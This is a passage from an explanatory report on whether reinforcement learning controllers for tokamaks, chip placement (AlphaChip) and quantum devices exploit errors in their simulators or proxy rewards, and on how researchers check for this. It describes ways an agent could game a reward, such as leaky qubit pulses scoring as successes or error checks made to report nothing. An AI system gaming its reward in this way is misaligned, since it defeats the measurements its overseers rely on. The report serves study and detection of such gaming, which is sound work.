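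After the repair, the team tested the simulator slightly outside its data by raising the plasma's starting current by 20%, from 140 to 170 kiloamperes. They made their predictions before the experiment and published them without later adjustment. Both attempts brought the current below the target of 40 kiloamperes, even though one lost some of its heating power and began with an instability that the simulator didn't include. With so few discharges, it is hard to say how reliable the method is, but the results show that a learned simulator can be useful a short distance beyond its data.

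*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* (Char, Abbate and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller for the DIII-D tokamak that was trained on a simulator fitted to 15,534 past discharges. The controller adjusted the beams that heat and spin the plasma. In rare cases the simulator's prediction errors exploded, so the researchers limited the simulated plasma's state, and how much it could change in one step, to the middle 95% of values in the data. This prevents the controller from earning reward in wildly unrealistic states, but it also excludes extreme states that a real plasma could reach.

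Char and colleagues decided against an uncertainty penalty because they would have had to tune its strength on the real machine, the DIII-D tokamak. The simulator worked well there for planning commands in advance. Control that reacted to live measurements was harder, though it showed promise for regulating the plasma's pressure. The simulator's uncertainty estimates were too low and its predictions were only moderately accurate on recent discharges, so ordinary prediction error could explain the difficulty.

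Sonker and colleagues named exploitation as a risk when they trained their later DIII-D controller. They fitted 25 simulators and picked one at random for each practice run, so that a policy could not depend on the errors of any single simulator. They then compared training methods by averaging the predictions of the same 25 simulators, so the comparison could not reveal an error that all 25 shared.

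On DIII-D, the plasma's rotation followed changes in the target but stayed offset from it, whereas the controller tracked better in simulation. Sonker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rougher live estimates mentioned earlier, and also report faulty actuators and changes to the machine over the years. This is therefore an ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the machine rather than a case of exploitation.

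The HL-3 results show how inaccurate a learned simulator can be without causing exploitation. When the team trained the simulator on discharges of 300 to 600 kiloamperes and tested it on one of 700, its prediction was off by 152.6 kiloamperes. Adding two or four discharges at the higher current to the training data reduced the average error by about 90%. The team avoided this problem in the controller by choosing a target of 300 kiloamperes, copied from a real discharge. They also limited how quickly the policy could change the coil voltages.

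The resulting policy controlled 17 coils on the real tokamak with no further training. In the first experiments, done when the team was still developing the system that controls the plasma's vertical position, it ran for only a tenth of a second at a time, and the plasma often disrupted after control returned to the conventional system. Once the vertical position system was ready for routine use, the team tried the same policy again. It ran for up to 0.4 seconds and none of the three discharges disrupted, so the earlier disruptions probably came from the rest of the control system.

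## Did chip placement agents optimise the wrong quantity?

Reinforcement learning agents that lay out chips train on an estimate of quality that takes little computation. The estimate predicts the length of the finished wiring fairly well, but it poorly predicts whether signals will arrive on time. To that extent, the agents optimised the wrong quantity. However, the published comparisons don't show that the agents exploited the estimate, and a program that optimised it harder usually produced shorter wiring in the finished design too.

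Chip placement agents work at design time, unlike the controllers of robots and plasmas. The policy arranges the parts of a chip once and does not run in the finished product. Engineers can therefore use slower design software to find a bad layout before anyone manufactures the chip.

### Why the true result comes too late

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred *macros*, which are large components such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are small logic gates. A *netlist* records which components each wire connects. Macro placement means choosing a position for every macro. Design software then places the cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routes the wires.

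Engineers judge a chip layout by its power, performance and area. Performance depends largely on timing. The clock sets a deadline for every signal, and a signal's *slack* is how long before its deadline it arrives, so a late signal has negative slack. *Worst negative slack* is the lateness of the latest signal, and *total negative slack* is the combined lateness of all late signals.

A Google team (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented the method later named AlphaChip in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. They explain that design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, while training needs tens of thousands of examples. Ten thousand 72-hour evaluations in sequence would take 82 years, so they wanted a reward that a computer could calculate in a few milliseconds.

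Their agent places the macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid that averages 30 rows and 30 columns. A simple program then places the standard cells in clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected components together, and pushes overlapping components apart. The agent's reward is zero until the layout is complete, and is then the negative of a *proxy cost*.

### What the proxy cost measures

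The proxy cost has three terms:

wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

The program estimates a wire's length as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that encloses all the points the wire must connect. For two points, this is the length of the shortest wire that runs only horizontally and vertically. For four points at the corners of a 1-millimetre square, the estimate is 2 millimetres, but the shortest such wiring is 3 millimetres. Mirhoseini and colleagues apply a correction for wires with many connections. Real wires also detour around crowded areas.

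Density measures how full the fullest grid cells are. Congestion estimates how much of the available wiring space the wires would use in the most crowded cells. Google's released code, Circuit Training, contained the program that calculates these terms but not its source code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reconstructed the calculation in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

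Cheng's team also found that the 2021 paper and the released code use different weights. The paper sets the density weight γ and the congestion weight λ to 0.01, while the code sets γ to 1.0 and λ to 0.5. Google engineers advised the team to use 0.5 for both, and it did.

The weights on wirelength, density and congestion can decide which layout counts as better. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* is a larger study by the same team, accepted by a journal in December 2025. Its test designs include BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros. On that design, a human expert's layout scored lower than AlphaChip's on wirelength (0.054 against 0.066) but higher on density (1.158 against 0.755) and congestion (1.260 against 1.053).

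AlphaChip's layout has a lower cost than the expert's when both weights are 0.5 (0.970 against 1.263). When both are 0.01, the expert's layout has the lower cost (0.078 against 0.084), assuming that the 2021 paper scaled the three terms in the same way. Wirelength makes up 7% of the cost of AlphaChip's layout in the first case and 78% in the second. The comparison at 0.01 is unfair to the agent, which had trained with weights of 0.5, but it shows that the ranking of the layouts depends on two weights whose values differ between the paper and the code.

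No term measures timing or power. Mirhoseini and colleagues included wirelength partly because it correlates with both.

### Google's first results

The 2021 paper did include a reference evaluation. Mirhoseini and colleagues ran the agent's layouts of five blocks from Google's AI chip, the TPU, through commercial design software, as far as an approximate first pass of routing. Compared with human designers' layouts for the previous TPU, the agent's had a smaller worst negative slack on all five blocks and shorter wiring on three. Their total negative slack was smaller on two blocks and larger on three.

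The paper's claim that the layouts were comparable or superior to human ones is therefore based on more than the proxy cost. But without a record of how these metrics changed during training, the results can't show whether the last part of training helped.

The same table shows that a layout can have less wiring but worse timing. On one block, an academic program called RePlAce produced 18.84 metres of wiring, compared with 20.80 for the agent and 20.74 for the human designers. But the latest signal in its layout missed the deadline by 193 picoseconds, compared with 11 for the agent and 18 for the humans. Mirhoseini and colleagues considered a layout unusable if its latest signal was considerably more than 150 picoseconds late.

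### Short wires and late signals

Many later studies reported only quick estimates. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, introduced ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits that researchers can take through the whole design process with free software. They tested six placement programs, including two that use reinforcement learning (ChiPFormer and MaskPlace), but not AlphaChip. Only eight of the 20 circuits contain macros.

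The table compares each program with the default macro placer in OpenROAD, the free design software. A value of 1 means the same result as the default, and lower is better.

| Program | Estimated macro wiring | Routed wiring | Power | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChiPFormer (reinforcement learning) | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.015 | 1.355 |
| MaskPlace (reinforcement learning) | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.051 | 0.978 |
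| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.015 | 0.995 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.062 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.015 | 1.025 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.013 | 1.540 |

ChiPFormer cut the estimated wire length by 32%, but the actual wiring was 2% longer and the total negative slack grew by 36%. MaskPlace had by far the worst estimated wire length but slightly better total timing than the default.

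The estimate in the table covers only the macros, not the standard cells, and Wang and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the length of the routed wires. The half-perimeter estimate correlated very strongly with routed length once the standard cells were in place. But routed length itself correlated only weakly with timing, so even a perfect estimate of it would predict timing poorly.

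The two problems would cause different failures. An agent that found layouts whose wires were estimated to be short but were actually long would be exploiting an error in the estimate, much as a robot exploits inaccurate friction in a simulator. If the wires really were short but signals still arrived late, the agent would be gaming the specification, like the robot that ran fast but lost its parcels.

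The link between estimated wirelength and timing can reverse from one circuit to another. The benchmark has seven layouts for one version of Ariane, a processor core, which make 21 pairs. In 18 of these pairs, the layout with the shorter wirelength, estimated after cell placement, had the worse total negative slack. For part of another processor, the layout with the shorter wirelength had the better total negative slack in 17 of 21 pairs. Changing the weight on wirelength would therefore not be enough to fix the proxy for both circuits.

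AutoDMP's layout of Ariane had 17% less wiring than the default but 3.2 times the total negative slack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design software adding fewer *buffers*, small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires. Having fewer buffers saved area and power but left some signals late. Timing also depends on the slowest paths rather than on the total length of all the wires.

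Most of the programs tested in the benchmark cannot enforce a minimum gap between macros, so they may pack macros too tightly for later software to fit the power lines or find room for cells. A score that ignores the gap could reward such packing, which makes this a plausible route to exploitation. Wang and colleagues list the problem among the errors they encountered, but they don't report how often it happened or whether the crowded layouts had scored better.

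### What happened when another method lowered the cost further

If low proxy costs came mainly from the proxy's errors, a program that reached lower costs should have produced a finished design that was little better, or worse. Simulated annealing provides a partial test. It starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and some that raise it, though fewer of these as the search goes on.

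Mirhoseini and colleagues had found that simulated annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than their agent's. Cheng and colleagues built a stronger version of annealing for their updated assessment. It runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses them nine times to replace the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. They compared it with Google's released AlphaChip model, which they first trained further on each design.

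Cheng and colleagues compared annealing with AlphaChip on three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies, and took every layout through final routing with commercial software. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and produced shorter routed wiring in seven. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot design, it used about 900 processor-hours, compared with 21,500 for AlphaChip, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

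The BlackParrot results show why a single case can mislead. The table gives results for an older 45-nanometre technology and a newer 7-nanometre one, and lists total negative slack as a positive number of nanoseconds.

| Layout | Proxy cost, 45 nm | Routed wiring, 45 nm | Total lateness, 45 nm | Proxy cost, 7 nm | Routed wiring, 7 nm | Total lateness, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 1,203 ns | 1.044 | 11.4 m | 2,044 ns |
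| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 0.908 | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 0.808 | 7.3 m | 425 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | 1.186 | 6.5 m | 357 ns |

In the older technology, each drop in proxy cost among the three automatic layouts came with shorter wiring and worse timing. In the newer technology, the same three methods ranked in the same order on proxy cost, but timing improved with each drop. The older results alone might suggest that the programs had sacrificed timing to improve their score.

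Individual comparisons in seven of the nine cases are similarly mixed. The layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter routed wiring in all seven and used less power in six, but it had better timing, measured by total negative slack, in only two. These cases give no sign that a lower proxy cost improves timing, though they are too few to show that it makes timing worse.

Timing also varies a lot by chance. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Proxy costs stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, but total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Ten annealing runs on the same design had a lower average proxy cost (0.926 versus 0.949), 11% less wiring and a lower average total negative slack (94 versus 160 nanoseconds). For this design, the method with the lower average proxy cost also did better on every final metric they averaged.

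The human layouts of BlackParrot are the clearest evidence against the proxy. They had the highest proxy costs in the table, because of density and congestion, but the shortest wiring and the best timing. Yet Cheng and colleagues report that in the 7-nanometre technology, the human and AlphaChip layouts of the larger designs finished routing with either no rule violations or similar numbers of them. The proxy apparently penalised crowding that the routing software could handle. An agent trained on it could therefore have improved its score by spreading components out, even if that made the wires longer.

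### Why a weak correlation isn't exploitation

Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy ranks AlphaChip's own layouts. They collected 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane with proxy costs below 1.0 and calculated *Kendall's rank correlation*, which is the share of all pairs of layouts that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

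| Final metric | Rank correlation with proxy cost | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wiring | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction, so the timing figures are compatible with no relationship. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this proxy is an unsound target.

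That is a fair criticism of the proxy, but it doesn't show that the agent exploited it. A noisy score can be a poor guide even if it has no errors that an agent would learn to exploit. The correlations in the table are also positive, so a lower cost was associated with slightly better results on average. If exploitation had dominated among these layouts, the best-scoring ones should have had worse results.

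Restricting the sample to good scores also weakens the correlation, because small random differences can easily change the order of layouts with nearly the same cost. The weak result for timing may not be stable. When the nine layouts from repeated training on the same design were compared in pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost had the better total negative slack in 31 of 36 pairs.

A direct test would be to save layouts at several points in one training run and take each through the full design process. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a test. By the grades of evidence used for robots and plasmas, AlphaChip is a case of mismatch between a training score and the finished product, although selection bias still makes the best-scoring layouts look better than they are.

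In some of AlphaChip's failures, the agent could not lower its proxy cost, so over-optimising that cost was not the problem. Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Google's public Ariane design into one with 532 macros. Training from scratch never converged on this design, meaning that the agent failed to settle on better layouts. On a smaller design, only one of two runs with the same machine, settings and random seed converged. Google's pre-trained model did converge on the 532-macro design, but it took 189 hours. Annealing took 10 hours to find a layout with a slightly lower cost and 12% less estimated wiring.

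### Google's objections and the critics' replies

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean argue that their critics did not test the method properly. They were responding to the 2023 assessment and to a critical article by Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher. Their main objection is that Cheng's team had not pre-trained the agent. AlphaChip is meant to learn from earlier blocks, and in the 2021 paper it trained on 20 before placing a new one. On Ariane, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained agent achieved in six.

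They also object that the 2023 tests used 26 programs to collect training experience instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. Cheng's team stopped some runs before they converged and tested 45- and 12-nanometre designs, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below. Wiring becomes congested at lower densities in newer technologies, so the proxy's weights may need adjusting for older ones.

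The updated assessment answers most of these points. Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of collecting programs to 256, doubled the suggested training length and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept eight graphics processors because an earlier Google paper had recommended that number. On Google's own public 7-nanometre design, their AlphaChip runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, lower than the 0.787 Google had published, which suggests that they ran the method correctly. Annealing reached a lower cost than either, 0.750.

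Pre-training remains harder to judge. Google's pre-trained model produced much better BlackParrot layouts than training from scratch, but on Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found that both took a similar time to reach a good layout. When they pre-trained their own models on variants of a larger design, training failed for the more varied sets. They also left out a newer option that uses a different program, DREAMPlace, to position the standard cells, because they wanted to test the original paper's claims. Google now recommends that option, so the study's main results don't show AlphaChip at its best.

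Goldie and colleagues point out that the 2023 study found weak but positive correlations between the proxy cost and every final metric except cell area, which AlphaChip treats as a constraint. They object that Cheng's team included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9 and tested only one design. They add that machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated targets, as when language models learn to predict the next word. This is a good reply to the claim that a weak correlation proves the method can't work, but it doesn't show that the method works, which depends on the finished layouts.

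Google's best evidence that AlphaChip's layouts do well on final metrics comes from inside the company. In a blind study in 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by those metrics, without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Goldie and colleagues say that licence terms prevent them from publishing the full comparison. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, as well as 7 in a general-purpose processor. The chip company MediaTek has announced that it extended the method for its own designs.

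Production use is meaningful evidence against severe exploitation. A layout that only scored well on the proxy would probably have failed the later checks, and Goldie and colleagues write that the TPU team took a long time to trust the agent's work. But outsiders don't know how many layouts the team rejected, or how a strong annealing program would have done on the same blocks. Checks that remove bad layouts can also make a product safe without making the training score any better. The same caution applies to the valuation of Ricursive, which AlphaChip's creators later founded. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $4 billion after its first main funding round.

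*Nature*, which published the 2021 paper, reviewed it again after critics raised concerns. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal concluded that little needed correcting, and in September 2024 it published an addendum and removed a note warning readers of the investigation. In his article, Markov had also raised the possibility of misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. Neither the addendum nor the dispute over misconduct settles how well the proxy predicts the final result.

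No outside group has settled whether the original results hold up. Cheng and colleagues wrote that, as of November 2025, they knew of no published reproduction by others. A second team at Google had replicated the results before the company released the code. Because the TPU blocks used in the 2021 comparison remain private, Google's engineers and the outside critics have mostly judged the method on different chips.

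### Rewards closer to the finished chip

Full routing is still too slow for ordinary training, so placement agents commonly optimise half-perimeter wirelength, as *DiversePlace* (2026) explains.

Some researchers have brought the reward closer to final chip quality. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes two earlier agents, DeepPR and PRNet, that receive feedback from cell placement and routing. This should reduce the error in estimating wire length, although it doesn't by itself bring timing into the reward. Wang and colleagues also note that both agents discourage density but don't strictly limit it, so they may let components overlap during training. A third agent, MaskRegulate, adjusts existing layouts and earns reward for regular arrangements, which is meant to improve the final power, performance and area.

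*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from layouts made by experts. This reward could capture considerations that are hard to write as a formula, such as leaving room for power lines. It might also correct the proxy's apparent bias against the crowded but effective layouts that experts made for BlackParrot. But a learned reward, like a learned simulator, could become unreliable for layouts unlike those it was trained on.

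## Does training on the quantum device itself remove the problem?

Training on the device removes the errors that come from simulating it. The reward can still be misleading, because it depends on imperfect measurements and may be only a proxy for what the researchers want. No published experiment seems to show a controller exploiting a reward measured on a real quantum device. In the largest experiment so far, Google's researchers checked for such exploitation and found that the real improvement matched the improvement in reward.

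Training on the device itself suits quantum devices better than tokamaks, because attempts are fast and a bad one doesn't damage the device. In a study described below, researchers estimated that one attempt would take 150 microseconds.

### Why a perfect pulse can fail on the device

A *qubit* is a physical system with two states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a combination of both. Many quantum computers use superconducting circuits as qubits, with the two lowest energy levels as 0 and 1. A *control pulse*, often a short burst of microwaves, changes the qubit's state. A *gate* is one step of a computation, which the computer carries out with one or more pulses. The policy here is often just a list of numbers that sets the pulses' shape.

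*Gate fidelity* measures how close the actual operation U comes to the intended operation V:

F = |Tr(U†V)|² / D²

U† is the inverse of U, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and D is the number of basis states, which is 2 for one qubit. If U and V are the same, the fidelity is 1. A pulse that should rotate the qubit by 180 degrees but goes 1% too far has a fidelity of about 0.99975.

The circuit also has higher energy levels. *Leakage* occurs when a pulse pushes the qubit into one of these, usually the third level (state 2). Shorter pulses contain a wider range of frequencies, so they are more likely to cause leakage. Haupt and Egger (2023), in *Leakage in restless quantum gate calibration*, simulated pulses that flip a qubit from 0 to 1. Leakage was about 0.001% for a 20-nanosecond pulse and 5.5% for a 3-nanosecond pulse.

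Engineers traditionally calculate a pulse from equations that describe the device. But the wiring distorts the pulse on its way to the qubit, neighbouring qubits interfere, and the hardware drifts. The equations don't fully capture these effects, a mismatch called model bias, so a pulse that is optimal for the equations can perform poorly on the device.

Sivak, Eickbusch and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Quantum Control with Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in simulation. They trained an agent to put exactly three photons into an oscillator by controlling a qubit attached to it. The agent trained with idealised gates, and the researchers then tested its policies with gates of realistic duration. Fidelity with the idealised gates kept rising, but none of the gains after the first 300 rounds of training carried over to the realistic gates.

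That stall meets the test for exploitation, since the later gains depended on an error in the training model. It is weaker evidence than a hardware trial would be, because the more realistic gates were also simulated.

Evidence from real devices is less clear. *ZZ-Interaction-Free Single-Qubit-Gate Optimization in Superconducting Qubits* (2023) reports that an optimised pulse leaked slightly more on the device than in simulation. Its leakage was 2.0 in 10,000 per gate, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary pulse of the same length. The difference was too small to limit the gate's fidelity, and there is no evidence that the extra leakage improved the pulse's score, so this is simply a mismatch between the simulation and the device.

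In reinforcement learning, "model-free" means that the training algorithm doesn't use the system's equations, but the rewards may still come from a simulator. Abedi and Schmitt (2025), in *Reinforcement learning entangling operations on spin qubits*, describe their agent as avoiding the model bias of older methods, yet they trained it on a simulated device. Their simulator includes several kinds of noise and a measured distortion of the pulses, which should make it more accurate, but a policy could still exploit its remaining errors.

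### Learning from one bit at a time

Many agents trained in simulators track the complete quantum state, but an agent on a real device can't. Each measurement of a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1, so the agent can't read the fidelity directly either.

Sivak and colleagues designed rewards that an experiment could provide. After each attempt, a short sequence of operations tests whether the oscillator is in the target state, and the agent receives +1 for yes or −1 for no. If the test is perfect, the chance of a yes equals the fidelity F, so the average reward is

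F − (1 − F) = 2F − 1.

A single reward is very noisy. Suppose one policy has a fidelity of 0.96 and another 0.95, and each gets one test. The better policy scores higher 4.8% of the time, the worse one scores higher 3.8% of the time, and otherwise they tie. To compensate, the agent tries many slightly different policies and changes only a little after each round.

In simulation, the agent learned to prepare states of one to ten photons, each with a fidelity above 0.99. Each policy had 85 adjustable numbers, and training took 4 million attempts, which the researchers estimated would need about 10 minutes of data collection on a real device. With the same number of attempts, Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, passed 0.99 only for one and two photons.

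An agent was also trained directly with gates much too short for the idealised description to hold. It could measure the qubit during each attempt and adjust its next step. It reached an average fidelity of 0.974, whereas policies trained with idealised gates did very badly under these conditions.

Baum, Amico and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Deep Reinforcement Learning for Error-Robust Gateset Design*, trained an agent on real IBM quantum computers over the internet. The agent built a pulse for a 90-degree turn in eight segments, choosing two numbers for each. After every segment, the program estimated the qubit's state from repeated measurements. Because measurement destroys the state, the computer had to start again and replay all the earlier segments before adding the next one.

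Training took between half an hour and an hour, most of it spent waiting for access to the computer. IBM's standard pulse lasted 36 nanoseconds. A learned pulse of 28.4 nanoseconds had an error of 3.7 in 10,000 per gate, about 25% lower than the standard pulse's, and a learned pulse of 12.4 nanoseconds performed about as well as the standard. IBM recalibrated its pulse every day, but the learned pulses remained competitive for up to two weeks without adjustment.

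For a gate that links two qubits, the learned pulse cut the error by a factor of up to 2.38. Simulated annealing, given the same reward on the same hardware, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from optimising on the device rather than from the choice of algorithm.

### How a bad pulse could score well

The review *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) warns that only a strategy that solves the task should earn the highest return. A reward measured on hardware can violate this condition in several ways.

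Training on the device can still miss leakage, in which a qubit leaves states 0 and 1 for a higher state such as 2. Haupt and Egger explain that superconducting processors normally distinguish only two outcomes and read state 2 as a 1. If two hypothetical pulses were meant to flip a qubit from 0 to 1, and one left it in state 2 instead, such a processor would read both results as 1.

| Invented pulse | Ends in 0 | Ends in 1 | Ends in 2 | Read as 1 |
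|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Leaky | 0.5% | 95.0% | 4.5% | 99.5% |

An agent rewarded for reading a 1 would choose the leaky pulse, even though it fails five times as often. A second flip would help expose the problem, because it should return the qubit to 0. A qubit stuck in state 2 would still read as 1, which now counts as an error.

Errors in preparing the qubit could also mislead an agent. If the qubit always starts 3 degrees behind its intended position, a 93-degree pulse would score better than the correct 90-degree pulse because it offsets the error. Repeating the pulse reveals the difference. After 21 repetitions, the correct pulse is still only 3 degrees off, while the 93-degree pulse is 60 degrees off.

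Baum and colleagues took precautions against both problems. Preparation and readout errors on their hardware were about 4%, far larger than the gate errors they wanted to reduce. They therefore repeated each candidate pulse different numbers of times, started from several states and corrected for known readout errors. For the single-qubit gates, they also measured the share ℓ of attempts that ended in state 2 and divided the fidelity by 1 + ℓ².

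At 4.5% leakage, this penalty reduces the score by only 0.2%. It becomes significant if repetition lets the leakage build up, and at 50% leakage it reduces the score by a fifth.

The finished pulses then faced a different test, *randomized benchmarking*. The computer applies a random sequence of gates that should return the qubit to its starting state. The share of correct results after m gates follows the curve

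Aα^m + B.

Preparation and readout errors affect A and B, while α depends on the gates. A pulse that only compensated for a poorly prepared initial state might look good after one gate, but its errors would show up in α as the sequence got longer. Baum and colleagues used sequences of up to 2,280 gates.

For the two-qubit gates, the factor of 2.38 came from a repetition test much like the training reward. A version of randomized benchmarking showed smaller improvements of about 25% to 70%. The learned gates beat the standard ones on both measures. Part of the gap between the two results may come from the agent fitting its reward, but most of it may have nothing to do with exploitation, because the benchmark tested a larger operation that also contained other gates, and the results varied between machines and days.

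Benchmarking gives less protection when it also supplies the training score. *Optimal quantum control using randomized benchmarking* (Kelly and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to tune gates with a small part of the full benchmarking procedure. *Leakage reduction in fast superconducting qubit gates via optimal control* (2020) describes a similar score that uses sequences of a single length. A single length gives only one point on the benchmarking curve, which can't show whether a pulse improved the decay parameter α or only the fit constants A or B. The researchers therefore ran the full benchmark on the optimised pulses at the end.

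Haupt and Egger studied how leakage affects such scores when the qubit isn't reset between runs, to save time. In their simulations, leakage made Kelly's score up to 33% less sensitive to gate errors. In a separate test of how far a pulse turns the qubit, the results became unreliable once leakage exceeded 0.5%, or 1% with resets. They consider the method safe for ordinary tuning because good modern gates have errors of around 0.01%. An agent that starts from random pulses, or tries very short ones, could spend part of its training above those limits.

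An agent that chooses when to stop can also make its results look too good. *Realizing a deep reinforcement learning agent discovering real-time feedback control strategies* (2022) describes an agent that measured a real qubit repeatedly until it judged that the qubit was in its lowest state. Such an agent tends to stop after a favourable reading, and some favourable readings are just noise, so using its last reading to evaluate it would overestimate its success. The researchers instead took a fresh measurement after the agent had stopped, which showed that it had cut the share of qubits in the wrong state by a factor of about 10.

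None of these experiments reports an agent that raised its reward through leakage, readout errors or preparation errors while its pulses got worse. This kind of exploitation is possible, but nobody seems to have observed it on hardware. The precautions may have prevented it, and researchers may discard bad pulses without publishing what went wrong.

### Error correction on Google's Willow processor

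Sivak later led a much larger experiment at Google, reported in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Sivak, Morvan and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used reinforcement learning to tune Willow, a superconducting quantum processor, with a reward that was explicitly a substitute for the real goal.

Error correction spreads one *logical* qubit over many physical ones. The processor repeatedly checks whether groups of physical qubits still agree in a particular way. A change in a check's result is a *detection event*, a sign that an error has occurred nearby. A separate program, the decoder, uses these events to work out a correction. The *logical error rate* is how often, per cycle of checks, the logical qubit is still wrong after correction.

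Researchers want to lower the logical error rate, but it is a poor training signal. Logical errors become exponentially rarer as the code grows, so measuring them takes more data. A single error rate also gives little guidance on how to adjust more than a thousand controls. During a real computation, researchers also don't know what the logical state should be, so they can't count the errors.

The agent instead minimises C, the average rate of detection events. In a simple model of the code, the logical error rate is proportional to

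C^((d + 1)/2),

where d is the *distance* of the code, a measure of its size. At distance 5, a 1% fall in detection events should therefore cut logical errors by about 3%.

In each round, the agent varies all the controls together to produce about 40 slightly different settings, and the processor runs about 100,000 cycles of error correction with each. Settings that produce fewer detection events receive higher rewards. Each check depends only on nearby gates, so the agent uses the check's result to adjust only the controls of those gates. At distance 5, a typical check depends on about 300 of the 1,582 controls.

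A controller could improve this reward without protecting the logical qubit any better, as can happen with a proxy cost in chip design. If a faulty setting made every check return the same result, there would be no detection events, and the logical qubit would have no protection. Less extreme settings could also make the checks miss some errors.

In one of two main tests of detection events as a substitute for logical errors, the researchers changed the controls slightly in random directions and compared the effects on both. For small changes, the two were related roughly as the model predicts. But training doesn't move in random directions. With so many controls, there could be a few directions in which detection events fall and logical errors don't, and random tests could easily miss them.

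The second check is more convincing because it used the settings the agent had learned. After every five rounds of training, the researchers measured logical errors under both the learned and the original settings. In ten runs that began after experts had tuned the processor, training cut the logical error rate by about a further 20%. In a separate run at distance 7, the percentage fall in logical errors was about four times the percentage fall in detection events, as the model predicts for that distance.

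The distance-7 settings also reduced errors in runs of other lengths and in smaller codes on the same chip. The researchers did not report how quickly errors fell as the code grew, a standard measure of progress, because they had tuned only the largest code, which might have biased the comparison in its favor.

They also made the starting controls much worse, until the logical qubit's final value was no better than a guess. After about 1,000 rounds, the agent had matched the expert settings. The substitute can therefore guide large changes to the controls as well as small adjustments, at least from that starting point.

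### What happened when the device drifted

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made several controls drift, some suddenly and some gradually, and compared settings that the agent kept adjusting with settings that stayed fixed. The agent held detection events below their starting level except for brief moments when the drift was too fast.

To rule out that the checks had just become worse at detecting errors, the researchers again measured logical errors. These were 24% lower on average than with fixed settings, and their variation was smaller by a factor of 2.4. When the researchers also adjusted the decoder, the reduction grew to 31% and the factor to 3.5. They used measured logical errors to train the decoder, working from saved data after the experiment had ended.

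These results are good evidence that the agent didn't exploit its reward in the runs tested, but they don't yet show a processor tuning itself during a long computation. *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors* (Sivak and Klimov, 2026) describes the system as steering the controls while the computation continues. On the hardware, though, each computation was a short run that stored a logical state for about 25 cycles, and the processor prepared a new state each time. The agent took about 130 rounds to recover from a sudden change, which is between 2 and 22 hours at one to ten minutes per round.

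The researchers tested uninterrupted steering only in simulation. With this method, the agent disturbs the computation it is meant to protect when it tries worse settings. Steering was still better than leaving the controls alone if the drift took longer than about 150 rounds to complete a cycle. Another simulation, with almost 40,000 controls, suggested that larger codes would not need more rounds of training.

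Neither simulation could have revealed exploitation of the reward. In both, a bad setting can only make gates less accurate, and the checks always work, so the agent cannot cause them to miss errors. On a real processor, the agent might be able to do so. Researchers could catch this by occasionally running a test with a known logical state, but during the computation they would see only the detection events that the agent is trained to reduce.

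## How is exploitation caught before deployment?

Google's researchers could check their quantum controller's reward by measuring logical errors on the same chip. For a walking robot or a tokamak, a comparable test takes hours of staff time and can damage the machine. Engineers therefore start with faster, safer checks, most of which need only a simulator.

### Scores and videos

The easiest check is whether a score is possible at all. Feldt distrusted his aircraft-braking programs because they became nearly perfect almost at once. Geometry and physics often set a firmer limit. For example, a robot can't reach its goal by a route shorter than the shortest clear path, so a shorter route in simulation indicates an error in the simulator or the scoring. This check misses exploits that raise a poor score to one that is good but still possible.

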